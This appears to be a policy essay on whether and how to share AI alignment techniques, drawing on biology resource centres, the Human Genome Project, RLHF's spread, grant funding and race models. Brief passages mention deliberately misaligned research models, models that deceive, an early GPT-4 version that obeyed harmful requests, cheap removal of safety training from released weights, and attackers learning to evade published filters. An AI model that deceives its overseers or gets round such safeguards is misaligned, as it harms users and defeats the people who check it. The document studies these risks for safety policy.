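Before 1999, scientists could often get Onco mice informally, although DuPont might object to how they used them. Cre-lox mice were much harder to get. After the agreements, citations rose by 27 per cent for Onco mice and 47 per cent for Cre-lox mice. The study included only 28 kinds of Cre-lox mice, so the difference could be partly due to chance, but it suggests that getting hold of a research tool matters at least as much as having permission to use it.

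Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, tested this more directly by studying biological resource centres, which store cells and microbes, check that samples are correctly labelled and send copies to any qualified laboratory. Checking matters because researchers had unknowingly worked for years with cell cultures overrun by HeLa, a fast-growing cancer line. Individual scientists have little reason to check samples for everyone else, and may prefer that nobody looks too closely at their own results.

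Resource centres tend to hold the most important materials, which scientists would cite heavily anyway. To account for this, the economists studied three collections that moved to the largest American centre for reasons unrelated to the materials' importance, such as a funding squeeze or a scientist's change of job. The collections contained materials from 108 published papers. The economists paired each paper with a similar one from the same journal and compared citations before and after the move.

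MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports that citations of the papers rose by 57 to 135 per cent, depending on the method. Citations rose by 70 per cent for papers in leading journals and by 116 per cent for those in lesser-known ones, perhaps because readers had more doubts about the lesser-known journals' papers that a check could settle.

Patents can't explain any of this, because the materials were already publicly available and free of patents before the move, as Furman and Stern note in the earlier version of their paper (2010). The move gave researchers easy access to reliable samples. Furman and Stern roughly estimate that resource centres reduce the cost of generating each citation by a factor of ten, so a funder might sometimes do more good by paying for a repository than for another research project.

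Alignment researchers train misaligned models to study how they fail, much as biologists breed mice with cancer. A paper about such a model is of limited use to a team that can't download the model. Someone could run a library of these models, check that each has the fault its label describes, and help newcomers use them.

### A rule that made scientists share every day

The Human Genome Project shows how funders can insist on sharing. In February 1996, its leaders met in Bermuda and agreed to release DNA sequences daily instead of waiting for journal publication. A 1992 policy had given laboratories six months to release their data. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*, a participant's account, adds that the scientists agreed to give nobody early access and pledged not to seek patents.

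*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to worm biologists, who had long shared unfinished data to catch errors and avoid duplicating work. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, proposed the same rule for human DNA. Concern about gene patents was another reason for the rule.

It helped that the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together funded 90 per cent of the project's human sequencing. Laboratories had to accept the rule to take part, even though Germany, France and Japan had conflicting policies and needed exceptions. In practice the project applied the rule flexibly. The scientists who produced the data also worried that others would publish the analysis first, so between 1998 and 2003 the project issued several clarifications about who could publish what.

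The Human Genome Project released its data daily, and the genes it released attracted more research than those whose data Celera restricted. Daily release suits alignment less well, because DNA sequences have a standard format that anyone in the field can read, while a day's results from a training experiment may mean little to outsiders. A funder could more usefully require researchers to release code, test data and failed attempts by a fixed date, and let them publish the first paper on their results.

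### How human-feedback training reached rivals

An AI team that reads about a new training method may still need code, data, computing power and people who have done something similar in order to use it. Gathering these can take a long time, as the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind publish the method, which they tested on video games and simulated robots |
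| September 2019 | OpenAI applies it to language models and releases code |
| January 2022 | OpenAI makes InstructGPT, a set of models trained this way, the default in its paid service for developers |
| April 2022 | Anthropic describes its own version and releases many of the human ratings it collected |
| September 2022 | DeepMind describes Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback |
| July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2, having collected more than a million comparisons between answers |

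The method was free to read from 2017, but it took more than four years to reach a major commercial language model. It then spread quickly, because ChatGPT's success from November 2022 gave every competitor a reason to copy it.

Anthropic did not learn the method only from the paper, because two of the paper's authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had left OpenAI and helped found the company. Meta is therefore a better test of whether publication spreads techniques. It trained the models that scored Llama 2's answers partly on ratings that its rivals Anthropic and OpenAI had released, but it still had to pay for a million comparisons of its own, which few universities could have afforded.

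A simpler technique can spread faster. In May 2023, researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's choices without first building a separate model to predict them. The method needed less computing power and had fewer components, so adopters had less to learn. Meta used it for Llama 3, which came out 11 months later.

Both techniques also made products better, so rivals might be slower to adopt a published method that made models safer but less efficient.

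### What developers share now

The main developers still publish alignment papers and release some tools and documents. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere jointly urged developers to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models.

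| Release | What it is | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec (February 2025 version) | Rules for how its models should behave | Public domain |
| Meta's Llama Guard 4 (April 2025) | A filter for harmful requests and answers | Meta's own licence, under which companies with over 700 million monthly users must ask permission |
| Anthropic's Petri (October 2025) | Software in which one AI system tests another through staged conversations | MIT licence, free for any use |
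| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (October 2025) | A model that sorts content according to a policy the user writes | Apache 2.0, which includes a patent licence |
| DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Interpretability tools for its Gemma 3 models | Creative Commons, with credit to DeepMind |
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) | The values and conduct it wants from Claude | Public domain |

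These releases are useful, and most have generous terms, although Meta's limit could exclude the very largest companies. But they are mostly tests, filters and statements of intent, not the software and data that developers use to train their own models.

Companies also appear to be publishing less. Stanford HAI found that the most capable AI systems are the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold training code and dataset sizes. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported on a study with a similar finding. Bratton (2026), in *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers*, writes that frontier companies are publishing less of their research.

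None of these sources counts alignment research separately, and companies may be more open about safety than about what makes their models capable. DeepMind's stricter rules give some reason to doubt this, because safety research often exposes weaknesses in products. The Financial Times reported that the rules made it harder to publish work that might expose such weaknesses. Its report drew on seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

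Counting papers can mislead. An article reposted by Roughly Daily cites an analysis in which Chinese companies consistently published more papers than American ones. A researcher quoted in the article argues that publishing in journals matters less than whether companies release enough code, data or model weights (parameters) for others to check the work and build on it. Furman and Stern's results support that view.

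### The Alignment Project

If companies neglect some research and publishing it brings no revenue, outside funders have to fill the gap. The largest public attempt so far is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads. It launched in July 2025 with £15 million, and new backers brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each.

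OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services support it. The other backers include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities such as Schmidt Sciences and Renaissance Philanthropy, and several investment funds. As well as money, researchers can get cloud computing and regular advice from UK AISI's alignment team. Instead of a grant, for-profit companies could receive investment in return for shares.

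The companies that back the project presumably expect to benefit from its findings. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, one supporter says the project complements its own alignment work and strengthens research more widely. The same logic applies in the earlier example, where five companies could each pay 6 for a technique worth 12 to each.

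Publicly funded research is not automatically free for everyone to use. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) says that researchers own whatever they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free, worldwide licence to use it and can license it to others. A university could therefore patent a technique and try to charge developers for it, though the Alignment Project could undercut the university by licensing them itself. Limits on publication vary by project and funder.

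Google's charity, Google.org, attaches stricter terms to some grants for research on cooperation between AI systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions* requires researchers who take that money to release their code and inventions under the Apache 2.0 licence within three months. This rule guarantees free access but may put off a startup that hopes to sell its work. A funder that mainly wants a technique to spread should probably prefer Google.org's rule, with exceptions for results that would be dangerous to release.

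### Paying for early research at a university

Grants can be a cheap way to pay for basic work. Murray and colleagues explain this with a model that Aghion developed with Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein. In the model, university researchers accept lower pay because they can choose what to work on, but they sometimes leave the topic. A company can keep them on the topic but has to pay them more.

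Suppose a technique needs two stages of research, each with a 50 per cent chance of success if the researcher works on it. The finished technique is worth 100. An academic costs 4 per stage and chooses to work on a given stage 60 per cent of the time. A company researcher costs 16 per stage but always works on it.

| Stage | Expected gain at a company | Expected gain at a university |
|---|---|---|
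| Second | 0.5 × 100 − 16 = 34 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 − 4 = 26 |
| First | 0.5 × 34 − 16 = 1 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 34 − 4 = 6.2 |

The company does better at the last stage, where a distracted researcher could waste a chance at a payoff of 100, and the university does better at the first, because success there leads only to another gamble worth 34. The calculation leaves out anything else an academic may discover after straying from the project.

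This suggests paying universities to study why models deceive people and leaving companies to build monitoring software based on that research. This would work only if universities can do the research, and some alignment experiments need models that only frontier developers have.

### What can go wrong with grants

A grant-maker has to choose projects before anyone knows which will work. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60. If each of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications took three days to prepare, researchers spent about ten working years on them.

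The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five tests for a proposal: whether it is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it. These tests are sensible but can conflict. The most original idea may look the least feasible, and a newcomer may have no track record. Funding 60 projects in fields from economics to cognitive science at least spreads the risk that the reviewers are wrong.

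Grants also give researchers less reason to finish than prizes do. The Alignment Project deals with this by paying monthly in arrears, after researchers report progress on agreed milestones. It can stop paying or ask for part of the money back if a team has no good reason for not completing the work. Teams must therefore cover their costs until each payment arrives, and an average grant spread over 18 months would pay £25,000 a month. That is easy for a university but harder for a small nonprofit, though the project may make one payment in advance.

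Milestones can show that a team did the work, but not that anyone can use the result. A funder could hold back a tenth of the grant, or £45,000 on average, until an independent group had run the code and got the same answer. The withheld money would act as a small prize and pay for the checking and tidying that academic careers do little to reward.

Dependence on a few funders may be the most serious weakness. Coefficient Giving supplied almost three-quarters of the grants listed for 2025, so much of the field could lose its funding if one charity changed its mind. Governments can change course too. When UK AISI announced the first awards, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. Later, according to the project's website, a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A laboratory can't rely on a fund that may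 run only once when it hires a doctoral student for four years.

Company funding might also lead researchers who hope for another grant to avoid studies that would embarrass a backer. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funds, and the application guidance lets each funder score proposals by its own criteria. There is no evidence that researchers have avoided such studies, and the staff who help applicants do not sit on the panel that judges proposals. Public funding without company partners would reduce the risk, but researchers might then lose access to the companies' models.

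### A research commons

In 2026 Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, proposed a larger alternative in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. The proposed research commons would bring together scientists from many institutions. Governments, charities and companies would supply money, large-scale computing power and access to the most advanced models. Konwinski doesn't expect the commons to match the budgets of the biggest developers, but thinks that scarcity could lead researchers to alignment techniques and tests that the companies overlook.

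The proposal addresses the right problem, since universities now have permission to use many alignment methods but can't try them on the strongest models. It is much vaguer about cost. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, and the Alignment Project's first round would cover less than 4 per cent of $1 billion. A commons that trained its own frontier models would need a much larger sponsor, which would have to keep paying to replace models as they went out of date.

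A smaller commons would be more realistic. Governments could pay for computing time and negotiate research access to the companies' models, while a permanent staff maintained code, test data and the library of deliberately misaligned models. Companies might agree to this more readily if they kept control of their weights, but they could then withdraw access from a researcher whose findings they disliked, so the public funders would need a contract that prevented this.

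## When could sharing an alignment technique do harm?

A research commons would help more people use and build on alignment techniques, but wider use doesn't always make AI safer. Some techniques also make models more capable, and some could lead developers to take bigger risks. A censor could also use a technique that makes models reliably obedient. These dangers rarely justify keeping a technique inside one company, but they can justify holding back certain details or sharing them only with vetted developers and testers.

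### The case for sharing everything

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that governments should publish their alignment methods in full, including code, training procedures and tests. Suppose the United States finds a better way to detect deceptive answers. If it keeps the method secret, its rivals go on building less safe systems, and an accident with one of those could harm Americans too. Publishing the method would make the rivals' systems safer. According to the essay, the United States would also keep its lead, because alignment methods don't help anyone train a bigger model.

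The essay doesn't expect governments to volunteer, so it wants laws that require publication and inspectors who check.

The argument for sharing is weakest when the technique is training with human feedback. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method doesn't help anyone train a bigger model, but a rival that learned it could offer a better product with a model less than a hundredth of the size.

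The essay concedes this point. It places alignment methods on a spectrum by how much they advance capabilities, with interpretability tools, safety tests and monitoring systems at the low end. For methods that advance both alignment and capabilities, it suggests removing the details that mainly help capabilities and accepting a small loss when that is impossible.

Removing those details can be difficult. Guest and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-4 with human feedback to be as helpful as possible, then trained it again to be harmless. A tester of the version in between found that it tried to satisfy any request, however harmful. Both rounds used the same basic method, so a developer that shared its software for teaching refusals would also share most of what is needed to make a model more useful.

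Alignment research can also speed up AI development indirectly. A technique that makes a model more useful helps it earn more money, which can pay for training a more capable one. The more useful model can also help with AI research. Guest and colleagues cite researchers who credited even interpretability with inspiring a design that lets models handle longer texts, but they doubt that such accidental insights matter much, because so many people are already trying to make models more capable.

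### Risk compensation

Risk compensation happens when people respond to a safer activity by taking more risk. Suppose the chance of a serious accident in a year is

pace of deployment × share of faults left uncaught

If the pace is 0.2 and a developer misses half the faults, the risk is 10 per cent. A shared technique that catches half the remaining faults cuts the risk to 5 per cent. But if the developer then doubles its pace to 0.4, the risk goes back to 10 per cent.

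A developer that always accepted a 10 per cent risk and went as fast as that allowed would use any safety improvement to go faster. The public might still benefit, for example by getting useful products sooner, but it would be no safer from accidents. The "dangerous valley", in which a company responds to a modest safety gain by releasing a system it had held back, is an extreme case of the same behaviour.

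The risk is higher when developers overestimate how well a technique works. Suppose the technique catches half of the remaining faults in today's models but only a tenth of them in the next generation. A developer that doubles its pace without noticing the difference faces a risk of 0.4 × 0.45, or 18 per cent. Guest and colleagues recommend that researchers say whether they expect a technique to keep working as models become more capable. This is especially important for a shared technique, because the people adopting it did not run the original experiments and may not know its limits.

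Extra risk-taking need not cancel all the benefit of a safety technique. In *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, Modeling Cooperation notes that people usually offset only part of the benefit of seat belts, bicycle helmets and other safety devices by taking more risks. It expects AI companies to offset more of the benefit, because they can use the extra safety to outcompete their rivals.

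### What models of AI races find

Modeling Cooperation's app is based on a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues, in which companies trade safety against performance. If everyone learns how to make AI safer, each company may build a more powerful system instead of a safer one, and total risk can stay the same. But in the model, risk always falls if companies are already building the most powerful systems they can.

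The accident formula shows why. Suppose shortages of chips and engineers limit every developer to a pace of 0.3. A reckless developer that already moves at that pace and misses half of the faults has a 15 per cent risk. The technique halves this to 7.5 per cent, because the developer can't go any faster. A cautious developer that started at a pace of 0.2 could speed up to 0.3, so its risk would fall only from 10 to 7.5 per cent.

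Sharing therefore does most good when developers are already racing as hard as they can. The model doesn't cover safety techniques that also raise the limit on performance, as human-feedback training does. Total risk can rise in this model too, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation thinks are highly unlikely to hold in practice.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe (2022), finds that sharing safety knowledge can backfire. It models two states that compete to use a risky technology but can wait until they understand it better. A disaster would hurt both. If the states are not yet using the riskiest versions, making those versions safer may persuade them to start.

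Suppose a state can choose between a weak version of a technology, with a 1 per cent risk of disaster, and a strong version, with a 20 per cent risk. The state would lose 100 in a disaster. If the rivalry is mild, the extra power of the strong version is worth 10, which is less than the extra expected loss of 19, so the state uses the weak version. If the rivalry is bitter, the extra power is worth 30, so the state uses the strong version. A shared technique then makes the strong version safer.

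| Rivalry | Risk before sharing | Risk if the technique cuts the strong version's risk to 8% | Risk if it cuts it to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1% | 8% | 0.5% |
| Bitter | 20% | 8% | 0.5% |

A modest improvement makes the mild rivals less safe because they switch to the strong version, but it helps the bitter rivals, who were already using it. A large improvement helps both. This could justify waiting to share a modest technique until researchers have improved it, but only where caution is keeping people from using something dangerous.

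#### When sharing narrows the leader's advantage

Sharing a technique that also improves capabilities can let rivals catch up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team's score is its skill minus the precautions it takes, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution, from 0 to 1, is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

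If all the teams know one another's skill, the leader chooses

precaution = lead in skill ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.8 and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. If sharing a technique cut the lead to 0.4, the risk would rise to 60 per cent. But if the gesture also built enough trust to halve enmity, the risk would return to 20 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries as one way to reduce enmity. They do not model shared safety knowledge itself, so these figures apply their formula to a case they did not study.

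*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that narrowing a lead can sometimes reduce the risk instead. When enmity is high, a capable state that is slightly behind may gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand, so the risk falls if it catches up. The results differ partly because teams in the earlier model choose their precautions once, while states in the later one can wait and learn.

Publishing the results of safety tests could also do harm, because rivals can learn from them how capable a model is. Armstrong and colleagues found that such information increases risk. In their race between two teams, with an enmity of 1 and skill ranging from 0 to 1, the risk is 50 per cent if nobody knows anyone's skill and 67 per cent if everybody does. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that rivals compete less when they learn they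 are far apart in capability, but cut back sharply on safety when they learn they are close. It also found that making everyone's capabilities public is less risky than having each state know only its own, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

#### How much weight can these models bear?

Nobody has tested these models on actual AI races, and their conclusions differ partly because their assumptions differ. For now, competition between frontier developers looks intense, which favours sharing. That could change if developers slowed down. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower capability development so that safety research could catch up.

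*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that risk a disaster only when their technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, which advances at a fixed rate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh, in which firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. Sharing a technique that reduced the danger without removing it could therefore weaken the firms' reason to hold back. Combining the technique with an enforceable limit on how fast firms advance would avoid this.

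Some developers may also ignore a shared technique. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that financial incentives may lead reckless developers to reject even convincing safety research, while cautious developers are more willing to act on it because of their leaders' values. If the technique is expensive to run, adopting it could slow the cautious developers and leave the reckless ones ahead. Making the technique cheaper or compulsory would help more than keeping it secret.

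### Sharing safety without sharing capabilities

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguishes openness about safety from openness about source code, science and capabilities. He thinks sharing safety techniques "seems unambiguously good" if it doesn't reveal too much about the other three. Outsiders may be especially useful in safety research, because developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works.

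Openness about code and science is more dangerous in his view, because it brings competitors closer together. Suppose a leading developer needs six more months to make a finished system safe. With a one-year lead, it can take that time. If its competitors have the same code and are only a month behind, pausing may let a less careful developer overtake it. A close race also makes it harder to use a safety method that slows the system down.

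Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare, but it can also intensify the AI race. Bostrom adds that openness does less harm when very advanced AI is still far away, because the information would probably have spread anyway before it arrives. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2017.

### The same method can serve a censor

Bostrom's judgment of "unambiguously good" assumes that whoever controls an aligned system has acceptable aims. Guest and colleagues call the opposite case the bad principal problem. If a government wants to use AI for mass surveillance, a better alignment technique makes its system more useful and less likely to go wrong. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* presents publishing alignment methods as a possible way to help prevent AI-enabled authoritarianism, but it also warns that a regime with AI enforcers would no longer depend on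 the loyalty of human ones. Such a regime would need its AI enforcers to obey reliably.

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a censor's toolkit. The methods that stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. They go through the main methods in turn:

- Filtering the training data requires great resources, but a model can't easily repeat facts it never saw.
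- Training on human preferences or written rules costs less. Whoever selects the raters or writes the rules decides which views the model favours, though users can sometimes get round the result.
- Hidden instructions and filters on a finished model are cheap and easy to change, but their effect is superficial.

Governments already do some of this. According to Ball and Hackemann, China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions for testing whether a model's answers are "safe", and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the required refusals concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Private owners can do it too. Ball and Hackemann cite Elon Musk's announcement that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model.

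Secrecy would do little to stop this now, because the basic methods have been public for years. But new research that makes safeguards harder to evade could still make a difference. Someone who wants a chatbot to discuss a forbidden historical event may use the same tricks as someone who wants help with a weapon, so a technique that defeats those tricks would stop both.

Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. They propose competition between different models, better audits, public education and more thought by researchers about misuse. An audit could compare a model's answers on political subjects with the developer's published rules. Such an audit would be useful in countries where auditors can work freely, but probably not where the government writes the rules.

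### When details help someone defeat a safeguard

People who want to misuse a model can also read research papers. The general idea of a safeguard, such as using a second model to check requests, gives them little help, but its exact data, settings and known weaknesses may help them much more.

Suppose 100 people try to misuse each of five companies' models. One company has a filter that stops 95 of its 100, while the other four each stop 60, so 165 attempts succeed in total. The first company then publishes its filter and all five use it, but attackers learn enough from the publication that the filter now stops only 85 of every 100. Successful attempts rise from 5 to 15 at the company that published, but the total across all five falls to 75, so the public is much safer.

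If publication cut the filter's success rate to 50%, however, 250 attempts would succeed. In this example, publication helps as long as the filter stops more than 67% of attempts. A company can reduce the risk by publishing the design and letting each developer train its own version on private data, because a trick that gets past one version may then fail against another.

Secrecy also does harm, because friendly researchers can't find and fix weaknesses in a safeguard they can't study. And it protects only models that stay under the developer's control. Guest and colleagues report that anyone with a model's parameters could remove most of its safety training for a few hundred dollars on ordinary computers. Releasing a safety technique and releasing a powerful model are therefore separate decisions with very different risks.

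### What rival states can share

Bucknall and colleagues examined which safety research rivals such as the United States and China could do together with the least risk (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). They considered whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm, and concluded that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable. Verification lets one side check a claim about the other's AI system, ideally without seeing the system itself. Protocols describe how to do something safely, such as report an incident, and need not reveal how a model works.

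Rivals shared safety technology during the Cold War. A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. It protects against theft and unauthorised use, so the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had such locks too. Between 1961 and 1963, the United States shared basic nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union.

Complex locks were harder to share because they were built into the weapon. Engineers had to teach practical details without revealing how the weapon worked, which took trust. In the 1990s, the United States withheld complex systems from China but shared some with Russia, whose scientists had worked with American scientists.

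Alignment techniques vary in how much a country must reveal to share them. One government could advise another in one sentence to check an AI agent's plan before the agent acts. Helping it build a reliable checker might mean discussing how both countries' models work. States could start by sharing ideas and test procedures, then move on to joint engineering if the early exchanges went well.

A leading state could also ask for something in return for sharing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and a trailing state gives up one dangerous kind of technology. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty offers a similar exchange, in which states that renounce nuclear weapons can get help with civilian nuclear power. Shared knowledge can work where cash would not, because it leaves the weaker state able to rejoin the race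 if the leader breaks the deal. When winning is very valuable, though, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small.

Threatening to withhold knowledge makes sense when the leader can withhold it without much harm to itself. The threat is weak for a technique that prevents shared disasters, because the leader would also suffer from an accident.

### Choosing how widely to release a technique

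Between publishing everything and keeping it secret, a developer has several choices. The matches in this table are judgements.

| Release | What it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the method, code and data | Interpretability tools and monitoring methods that add little to capabilities | Anyone can use them, including censors |
| Publish the method but hold back some details | Filters against misuse, and tests whose questions must stay private | Outsiders can't check everything |
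| Publish after a delay | A weakness that other developers need time to fix | Someone may find or leak it first |
| Share with vetted developers and testers | Techniques that also improve capabilities a great deal | Small developers and independent critics may be left out |
| Keep it inside one company | Details that apply only to that company's systems | Nobody else becomes safer |

Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some dual-use findings only with people who work on safeguards for powerful AI, which could be done through national AI safety institutes or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But they think this will often be the wrong choice, because restricting access makes results harder to check and build on. A private exchange among large developers would also have to avoid the competition-law problems that carmakers ran into.

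In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to a different kind of discovery. Their AI systems had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies said they were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause in the research.

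The statement is a good precedent for handling a newly discovered way to defeat many companies' safeguards. Attackers can use such a discovery at once, while defenders need time to replace the affected safeguards. The statement is a weaker precedent for withholding a new safeguard, because delay leaves other developers without the protection.

Developers also have a commercial reason to describe a valuable technique as too dangerous to share. An outside body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could examine the technique privately and decide who needs it. Any restriction could expire after six months unless the developer showed that publication would still do more harm than good.
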